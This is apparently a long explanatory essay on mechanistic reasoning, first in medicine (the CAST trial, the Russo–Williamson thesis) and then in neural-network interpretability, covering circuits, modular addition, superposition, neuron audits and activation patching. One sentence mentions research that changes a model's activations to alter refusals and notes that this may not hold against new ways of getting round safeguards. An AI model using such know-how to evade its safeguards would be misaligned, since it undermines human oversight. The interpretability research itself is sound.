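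The case for the drugs rested on two claims, that the drugs suppress extra beats and that suppressing extra beats prevents deaths. The researchers had confirmed the first claim in every patient. The evidence for the second was that patients with extra beats died more often. But the beats might only have been a sign of heart damage that was the real cause of death, like the barometer reading before a storm.

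Nobody knew everything else the drugs did to a damaged heart, either. Howick and colleagues think the drugs set off an unsuspected mechanism. They point out that drugs of this type can cause irregular heartbeats as well as prevent them, which would fit the many deaths from irregular heartbeats. However, Echt and colleagues concluded that the mechanism behind the additional deaths was still unknown.

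The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild irregular beats after a heart attack "does not improve survival". The results do not establish this, because the drugs may have affected survival by some other route, so giving them was not an intervention on those beats in Woodward's sense. Suppressing the beats might have helped a little while the drugs' other effects did greater harm. The results do show that patients like these should not take encainide or flecainide.

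The two cases also required different amounts of knowledge. To predict that humans would not get tumours in the way rats do, researchers had to find one necessary condition that humans lack, but they would have had to know every important way a drug affects survival to predict that it would save lives.

Predictions of benefit based on a mechanism can still succeed. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick 2011) gives the example of large goitres, swellings in the neck that obstruct the airway. Clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and rarely causes serious harm. Since a smaller obstruction lets more air through, doctors could predict that radiotherapy would help these patients breathe, and a later trial confirmed it. Unlike the prediction about the heart drugs, this one had good evidence for each link in the mechanism, and researchers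 had already looked for harmful side effects.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Cases like CAST help to explain why evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks types of evidence by reliability, puts randomised trials near the top and reasoning from mechanisms at or near the bottom. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a different view, now known as the Russo–Williamson thesis. It holds that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally have to establish two things:

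- The supposed cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that might explain the correlation.
- Some mechanism connects them and can account for the correlation.

Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, emphasises that researchers only have to establish that a mechanism exists, not how it works. Williamson's thesis is about evidence, so someone could accept it and still reject Glennan's view that mechanisms make causal claims true.

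The main argument for the thesis is that a correlation can have many explanations. For example, two large studies found that certain cancers were more common among the heaviest mobile phone users. IARC had only weak evidence of a mechanism, and judged chance or bias the most likely explanation.

Howick objects that doctors accepted aspirin without knowing its mechanism, and that researchers still do not understand general anaesthesia well. Patients can also die while doctors wait for a mechanism. Ignaz Semmelweis had evidence that antiseptic procedures would prevent deadly infections after childbirth, but other doctors rejected it, arguably because germ theory was not yet available to explain it. In other cases a plausible mechanism was misleading. Researchers expected hormone replacement therapy to protect women's hearts, partly by reducing fats in the blood, but a randomised trial suggested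 that it made women more likely to die of heart disease.

Williamson replies that trials can themselves provide evidence of a mechanism. If enough good trials find a large effect, and researchers can exclude chance, bias and other explanations, some mechanism must connect the treatment to the outcome. On this reading, the thesis requires two conclusions but not two kinds of study, so the example of aspirin does not refute it. Howick objects that this is circular, because it infers the mechanism from the effect that the mechanism is supposed to help establish. The inference does not seem circular if the trials have excluded the alternatives, but then a defender of trials can ask what the thesis adds.

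Williamson thinks knowing the mechanism makes a difference when other evidence is better than the trials. One example is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Early non-randomised studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to 80%, and doctors understood very well how it worked. Researchers still ran several randomised trials, and babies who did not get the treatment died. Williamson argues that the trials were unnecessary.

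Evidence about mechanisms can also count against a trial's result. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici reported a trial that randomly divided into two groups 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. In 2000 someone said a prayer for one group, and the patients in that group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Williamson rejects the result because no known mechanism would let a prayer affect the past. Howick rejects it because of weaknesses in the trial: the effects were tiny, the prayer did not reduce deaths, and it is unclear whether Leibovici chose the other outcomes in advance. These are good criticisms, but a drug trial with the same weaknesses would probably leave us unsure, whereas hardly anyone would take seriously the idea that the prayer worked. Knowledge of mechanisms seems to explain some of that difference.

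Philosophers still disagree about the Russo-Williamson thesis. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds it ambiguous, partly because "mechanistic evidence" can mean either a type of study or evidence that a mechanism exists. Illari defends only two weaker versions. Wilde notes that researchers seem to have established that smoking causes lung cancer without establishing a mechanism, an apparent counterexample to a strong version of the thesis. *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* defends the thesis and extends it beyond medicine.

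The two sides are closer than their slogans. Howick thinks that good reasoning from mechanisms deserves a higher rank as evidence and can sometimes be enough by itself, as with goitres. Williamson accepts that trials can sometimes be enough. They mainly disagree about whether researchers must always establish that a mechanism exists, or whether doing so is one useful kind of support among others. If establishing a mechanism means more than inferring it from the trials, these cases fit better with the view that it is one kind of support among others.

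### What a prediction from a mechanism needs

Researchers can predict a new case without knowing every detail of a mechanism, but they need to know enough about the stages where the new case might differ. IARC concluded that the chemical benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in humans, although it had no studies comparing people's measured exposure to the chemical with their rates of cancer. It based this conclusion on excellent animal experiments, a detailed account of the mechanism in animals and strong evidence that the mechanism in humans is similar.

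Even when researchers are right about one mechanism, their prediction can fail because another mechanism produces the same outcome. By 1982 researchers had established that the chemical DEHP causes cancer in animals. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating of the risk to humans because new evidence suggested that rats and mice developed liver tumours through a process that was not relevant to humans. IARC had used similar reasoning for saccharin. But by 2011 researchers had evidence of other pathways, some relevant to humans, and IARC raised the rating again.

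Other pathways can also cancel a mechanism's effect. In the 1930s Nikolaj Anitschkow had strong evidence that cholesterol in food damages rabbits' arteries, and that the mechanism responsible also occurs in humans. But rats and some other animals that do not live on plants did not show the same link between diet and damage, which suggests that something in their bodies counteracts the effect. Humans might have had the same protection, so Anitschkow could not conclude from the shared mechanism alone that cholesterol in food damages human arteries.

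The body may also compensate for a change. In the laboratory, St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. We might therefore expect people who take it to have lower steroid levels, but a clinical study of one group of steroids did not find this, presumably because some other process compensated. Experiments on isolated enzymes could not have revealed such a process if it depends on other parts of the body.

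The organisation also has to be similar in the new case. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu provided extra food, health care and nutrition advice for young children and their mothers. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect, although food nourishes children in the same way in both places. In rural Bangladesh, men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law was in charge of food. Families often gave the extra food to other members or used it to replace meals. Advising mothers and supplying food could not help much if mothers did not control what their children ate.

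Someone who understood these households might have predicted the failure, but would still have had to choose a remedy carefully. Howick and colleagues imagine officials giving the food directly to mothers, which could make their husbands and mothers-in-law resentful and even abusive. This remedy would change the organisation again, and the officials would need to predict those effects too.

Sometimes doctors can check the organisation in each patient. Most strokes happen because an artery in the brain is blocked or has burst. Aspirin helps patients with a blocked artery but may harm those with a burst one. A brain scan can show which kind a patient has had, so doctors can tell which earlier results are likely to apply without first trying aspirin.

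## How does reverse-engineering a neural network show which properties matter?

Researchers can read and change any number in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, but they usually cannot explain how the network does what it does. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that tries to work out a network's mechanism from its numbers.

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a neuron as a unit that takes in numbers from several other units and puts out a single number. This number, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. In a simple design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. With weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation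 of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give zero. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time so that the network's outputs get closer to the right answers.

Researchers therefore know the exact rule for every neuron and can repeat any experiment perfectly. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) explain in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers don't know the algorithm, meaning the steps by which the network gets from a photograph to the word "car". Nobody designed that algorithm. Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to their microchip, but engineers had designed the chip and could say what a correct explanation would look like.

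### Features and circuits

The best-known proposal for finding such algorithms came from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. They studied InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to say what is in a photograph, and made three claims that they called speculative:

- Networks consist of understandable *features*, such as edges and curves in early layers, and wheels and floppy ears in later ones.
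- The weights connect features into *circuits*, which carry out computations that people can follow.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond strongly to curves at a particular angle. They also respond weakly to straight edges and corners, but *Curve Detectors* treats these weak responses as a by-product of how the network detects curves, not as a separate function.

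In one of the circuits, a neuron that responds to cars gets its inputs from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows raise its activation when they are in the upper part of the area it covers and lower it when they are in the lower part. Wheels have the opposite effect. A picture of a car with its wheels above its windows would contain the same parts but activate the neuron less. The weights therefore show that position matters and why, much as the pins in a lock show why the depth of a key's cuts matters.

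Researchers in this field use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as being a curve, and for the neuron or pattern of activations that represents that property. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophers' distinction between a representation's content, which is what the network represents, and its vehicle, which is the part of the network that represents it. The dispute over neurons later in this section is mainly about vehicles.

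### Are circuits mechanisms?

In 2024 the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued that interpretability research seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophical sense, and Williams and colleagues agree. The car circuit seems to meet the minimal definition, since its parts excite and inhibit one another and are organised so that together they recognise cars.

A computer that runs a neural network is a physical system, and changing a weight stored in its memory changes what it does next. The network can therefore be explained causally, even though it is also a mathematical function and numbers do not affect each other. A circuit describes this physical system at a higher level, just as "the total number of signals" describes the receptors that respond to cold. The circuit's organisation consists of which activations affect which others, and has little to do with where they are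 on the chip, because two strongly connected neurons may be far apart in the computer's memory.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set stricter conditions. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it

- is about the network itself rather than the larger system around it,
- refers to things that really exist inside the network,
- traces a step-by-step causal chain to the behaviour, and
- makes predictions that could turn out false.

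They also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations. For example, the lock with extra gaps and the lock with two cylinders both open with the same two existing keys, so an explanation of one could predict every result so far and still be wrong about the other.

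These philosophers disagree about whether each network has a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, at least as an ideal. Much of the field talks as if this were true. For example, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write of "carving neural networks at their joints" in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without calling any one of these the true level, and that the best way to divide up a network depends on what researchers want to do with it.

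Williams and colleagues seem right that a network can have several good descriptions, and that the choice among them can depend on our purposes. But even a pluralist needs some test for whether the parts in a description work as described.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that reverse-engineering depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. They call this the *principle of explanatory optimism*. Training does not guarantee that it holds. The best evidence for it comes from small networks that researchers have reverse-engineered almost completely.

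### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that had learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network was a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It took two numbers *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 112, scored every possible answer *c*, and gave the *c* with the highest score as its answer.

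There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It learned to add nearly all the others correctly too, so it had not just stored the answers. They found that it treats numbers as positions on circles:

1. It converts each number *n* into a point on a circle, at the angle 2π*kn*/113. The whole number *k* is the *frequency*, which is how many times the point goes round the circle as *n* runs through all 113 values. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
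2. For each frequency, it combines the waves for *a* and *b* to get the point for *a* + *b*. This uses identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It compares this point with the point for each possible answer *c*, and adds up the results for all the frequencies.

Leaving aside that some frequencies count for more than others, the score for *c* is

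*score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)*

where *p* is 113 and the sum runs over the five frequencies. If *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either zero or a multiple of *p*, so every cosine is 1. The formula also deals with going past the end of the clock, because a full turn round a circle leads back to the same point.

A smaller clock shows why the network needs several frequencies. Suppose *p* is 7 and we want to add 5 and 4. The ordinary sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

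| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a small error could change the result. With each of the other two frequencies, different wrong answers score 0.62. When we add the scores from all three frequencies, the right answer gets 3 and every other answer gets −0.5.

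The problem is much worse with 113 numbers. With any single frequency, some wrong answers would score 0.998. If the five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets only about 2.6.

This explanation shows that a number's position on each of the five circles matters in the network's computation. Whether the number is odd or even has no role of its own, and neither does its position on a circle for another frequency, such as 20. Networks that start from different random weights often end up with different frequencies, so a frequency that matters in one may not matter in another that gives the same answers. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to learn which frequencies matter there.

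### Taking frequencies away

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by ablation. They broke the network's scores down into waves, set some to zero, and measured the *loss*, a number that is higher when the network gives less probability to the right answers. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but not when they removed any other. When they removed all the others at once, the loss fell by about 70%, so those waves had been slightly hurting the network's performance.

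Removing all the other frequencies together rules out the possibility that two apparently useless ones were backing each other up, which removing them one at a time could have missed. It also supports the claim that the five frequencies are enough for the task, which removing only those five could not show.

The explanation also accounts for *grokking*, in which the network got the training pairs right early on but failed on new pairs for a long time, then improved on them quite suddenly. When Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies, they found that the circuit had been growing gradually while performance on new pairs was still poor. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost the answers it had memorised. Performance on the training pairs stayed perfect throughout, so checking only those pairs would not have revealed that one mechanism was replacing another.

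### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described another way a network could add modulo *p*. They gave the name "clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. The alternative finds the midpoint of the straight line between the points for *a* and *b*.

On the clock with seven numbers, 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 all give 2. At frequency 1, the midpoints for these four pairs lie on the same line through the centre of the circle, and every other answer has its own line. The lines divide the circle into slices like a pizza, and the network can determine the answer from where the midpoint falls.

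The midpoint method works poorly when two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint falls near the centre, where the slices are narrow and easy to confuse. The midpoint of the points for 3 and 6, for example, is only 0.22 of the way from the centre to the edge. At frequency 2, the same midpoint is 0.90 of the way out. So a pizza network also needs several frequencies, partly for a reason that doesn't apply to the clock.

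Clock and pizza networks could both answer perfectly, so their answers alone did not reveal which method they used. Zhong and colleagues told them apart partly by testing whether the score of the right answer depended on how far apart *a* and *b* were. It should in a pizza network, because that distance determines how close the midpoint is to the centre, but not in a clock network. Attention is the part of a transformer that lets it combine information from different positions in its input. Transformers with ordinary attention tended to behave like clocks. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it always weighted *a* and *b* equally, the networks tended to behave like pizzas.

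Later researchers have questioned whether these are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both are versions of one method, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, we can identify a number below 15 from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. Similarly, each frequency carries rough information about the answer, and only one answer fits all of it well. Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further, concluding from a study of whole groups of neurons together in hundreds of networks that fixed and ordinary attention lead to equivalent representations and the same algorithm.

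Part of this disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm if the description is only "combine rough information from several circles", but they differ if it includes how the network combines *a* and *b* on each circle. The disagreement is also partly about the facts of what trained networks do. Researchers can measure whether the distance between *a* and *b* affects the scores in any given network, and the result does not depend on how they count algorithms.

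Slightly harder tasks have caused more serious conflicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss two groups of researchers who analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory explanations, though each seemed valid on its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest preferring explanations that are simple, succeed on new data, and are hard to adjust to fit contrary results. These standards are sensible, but two explanations could meet all of them equally well.

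### One neuron, several jobs

Most neurons in the middle layer of the addition network each deal with a single frequency, so they were fairly easy to sort. In larger networks, many neurons seem to have several unrelated functions, and researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The neuron seems to respond to cats and cars separately, rather than to a property they share, such as sleekness. *What are polysemantic neurons* reports that researchers generated many images that strongly activate neurons like this one and found only cats and cars. A neuron that detected sleekness should also have responded to snakes and ferrets.

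The leading explanation has been *superposition*. On this hypothesis, a network with more features than neurons represents each feature with a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each feature activates a different pair. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features. If cats activate neurons 1 and 2, cars activate 1 and 3, and dogs activate 2 and 4, then neuron 1 responds to both cats and cars, and neuron 2 responds to both cats and dogs. A neuron in the next layer can still detect cats by responding only when 1 and 2 are both active.

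This code works only if few features occur at once. A picture with a car and a dog would activate all four neurons, and the next layer would wrongly detect a cat. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic built small networks in which they could watch polysemantic neurons form. Their *Toy Models of Superposition* found that networks represent extra features when each one is rare enough that such mistakes matter little.

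If superposition is common, neurons are often the wrong parts to study. Ablating neuron 1 would affect the network's processing of both cats and cars, so calling it a "cat neuron" would be as misleading as calling something on Jonas and Kording's chip a "Donkey Kong transistor". Combinations of neurons would be better parts to study. Researchers picture these combinations as directions in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

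But a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose one feature raises the activations of two neurons, while another raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, but the network doesn't need superposition to represent them because it has as many neurons as features.

Researchers have tried different ways to separate the features that a single neuron responds to. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) look at which earlier parts of the network activate the neuron on different occasions. If one circuit activates it for cats and another for cars, they treat it as two "virtual" neurons.

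A more popular method is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand. It converts the activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list as accurately as it can. For the layer with four neurons, a successful autoencoder would produce a list of six numbers, one for each feature. When neurons 1 and 2 were active, only the number for cats would be above zero. Anthropic's researchers reported in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that they had extracted many interpretable features this way from a one-layer language model in 2023, and from the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

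Researchers have to choose how many features the list contains, and this choice affects which features they find. A longer list may split one feature into several narrower ones, and nothing in the method determines which version is right. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for people who expect a single true set of features. But it is also a practical problem, because researchers may be studying parts that the network does not use. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems.

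### A neuron for cats and cars, or for V shapes?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata had worked on *Zoom In* with Olah and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The essay's main claim is that we can understand most neurons directly, without an autoencoder.

In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 describes Cammarata's new reading of the cat and car neuron, which he thinks detects V shapes. It responds to cats, the pointed faces of foxes, the tapering fronts of cars, flames and jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels inhibit it. On this account, earlier researchers missed the pattern because the programs they used to generate images drifted towards animals, which are very common in the network's training pictures.

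As with the cough and the chalked cue, the question about the neuron is which property of the cause matters. Cats' faces and car fronts both contain V shapes, so the neuron's response to both doesn't show whether it responds to "cat or car" or to the shape. Flames and water jets have the shape but aren't cats or cars, so a strong response to them would be good evidence that the shape matters, though it would conflict with the earlier report that only cats and cars worked. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that such generated images are reliable in general, and those doubts apply to improved versions too. A more direct test would be to make the front of a car rounder in a photograph, change nothing else, and see whether the activation falls.

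*Zoom In* introduced superposition with the example of a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, which is useful for recognising both cars and dogs.

To test what happens when a layer has too few neurons, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Superposition would have made each of the ten respond to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, they detected broader features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. This counts against the idea that any shortage of neurons leads to superposition. But curves at different angles are easy to merge, and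 a language model that has to store thousands of unrelated facts may not be able to save neurons this way.

For most of the neurons that still look polysemantic, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron's new functions develop from its old ones. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This plausibly explains how the neuron acquired these functions, but it doesn't show that they are now a single function. Later neurons receive only its current activation, which may not distinguish "iy" from "do it yourself" any better than it would distinguish an unrelated pair.

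### Measuring neurons in language models

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron *poles* had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that does one job when positive and another when negative counts as having one job per pole. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and on which activations researchers ignore as too weak.

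The following month Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published Goodfire's more detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many groups of neurons and uses only a few of the groups for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. They reported three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
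- Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues judged this by tracing which earlier neurons drove each one and which later neurons used its output.
- AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Another model could use the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When researchers replaced the neuron with a simulation based on the description, they recovered 73% of the performance that they could have restored after ablating it.

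The simulation is the most demanding of these tests, because it checks whether a description can replace the neuron inside the working model. The 95% is less impressive, since passages about a topic such as Colorado are easy to tell apart from random text. It would be harder to tell them apart from similar passages that do not activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also caution that their descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

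A neuron's effect on later parts of a network can be simpler than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they report that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

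A reply by inneratom-ai (2026) in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* tested how many neurons each of 23 models needs if its loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In every family of models without separate experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
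| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The model that Goodfire tested also needs more neurons than the original figure of 7.8% suggests, because Tigges and colleagues left intact one group of neurons that is always on. If we count that group, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. An explanation of how a large model produces even one token could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, although this does not refute the claim that single neurons are understandable.

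### What the critics dispute

Other researchers were sceptical of Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the replies that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is mostly a guess and leaves the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and worries that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall outlook. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

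Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now, because Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows have since published measurements. Those measurements cover only a few open models, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods would work on models whose designs are secret.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons whose function we can describe. Hilton estimates how much of a model's working we understand, which also depends on how the neurons combine. For the addition network, researchers can say both that a particular neuron deals with frequency 14 and how the frequencies together pick out one answer. If they knew only which frequency each neuron dealt with, they could not explain why the network needs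 five of them. Most of the new results about language models describe single neurons, and only a few show how neurons work together.

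## What do interventions inside a neural network establish?

To find out how the parts of a network work together, researchers change one part while the network is running and see what happens to the output. They disagree about what these experiments show, though rarely about the results themselves.

### A circuit for finishing a sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence.

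A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

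The parts they studied were *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The heads add their outputs to a running total that later layers read. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, in which three groups do most of the work:

1. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and record where the name appeared before.
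2. S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to the end of the text, where it makes the next group attend less to "John". (The S stands for "subject".)
3. Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

### Removing and replacing activations

The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the head's usual output. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the results were noisy. They therefore replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Ben gave a drink to". The average preserves what these sentences have in common, including their grammar, but loses which name appeared twice.

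Activation patching uses the head's output on one particular sentence instead of an average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure, which we can apply to Mary and John with invented numbers:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and save its activations. Mary's logit minus John's is 3.5.
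2. **Altered run.** Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer is now "John". The difference is −3.5.
3. **Patched run.** Run the altered sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the output saved from the clean run. The later layers respond to the new value. The difference is now −1.4.
4. **Comparison.** Work out how much of the gap between the first two runs the patch has closed.

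Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the comparison as a fraction:

*recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)*

Here it is (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5), or 0.3. The head's output restores 30% of the difference between the two sentences.

The choice of altered sentence determines which property the experiment tests. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If we patch in activations from "The Louvre is in", we find parts that respond to the landmark. If we instead patch in activations from the original sentence in Italian, we find parts that respond to the language. Neither experiment finds parts that respond in the same way to the original and altered sentences, even if the model needs them to answer.

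What a patch establishes also depends on its direction. Copying clean activations into the altered run shows which parts are enough to restore the right answer, while copying altered activations into the clean run shows which parts the answer needs. Suppose a third part gives the right answer only if parts A and B both work. Restoring A in the altered run doesn't fix the answer, because B is still wrong, but spoiling A in the clean run makes the answer wrong. If either A or B is enough, as with the two pumps in the cellar, restoring A fixes the answer and spoiling A doesn't change it.

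*PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, therefore goes too far in concluding that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere if a patch leaves the output unchanged. The information could have been in A but had no effect on the output unless B was also restored.

Wang and colleagues mostly used *path patching*, a refinement in which the replacement affects only one route out of a head. They began at the output and found three heads, the Name Movers, that directly raised the correct name's lead, and two that lowered it. They then looked for heads that influence what the Name Movers attend to, found the S-Inhibition Heads, and worked backwards from there.

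### What a positive result licenses

If patching an attention head changes the model's answer, we can conclude that the head's output makes a difference to this measurement, on sentences like the ones tested, when we replace it in this way. Patching is excellent evidence for that limited claim. Researchers set the head's output directly, so nothing else determines it, and it can affect the answer only through the later parts of the network that take it as input. Patching therefore meets Woodward's definition of an intervention better than almost any experiment on an animal.

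Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss experiments that make a model refuse a request by changing its activations. A success shows that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the change would work against new ways of getting round the model's safeguards.

Researchers need to test the heads together to support a claim about a whole circuit. In their test of *faithfulness*, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit except the parts they had left out of the study, and the right name kept 87% of its lead. But a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, did about as well.

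They therefore added a test of *completeness*. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have similar effects. The effects were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for sets whose removal would affect the two differently, they found one where the results differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit was therefore missing something important, although it could perform most of the task by itself.

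### When the network makes up for a loss

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now performed the Name Movers' function. They identified eight of these heads and called them Backup Name Movers. Only four of the eight had closely resembled Name Movers before the ablation.

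They suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages backups. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study was about 70%. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 1 to the right name's lead would make it appear to add only 0.3.

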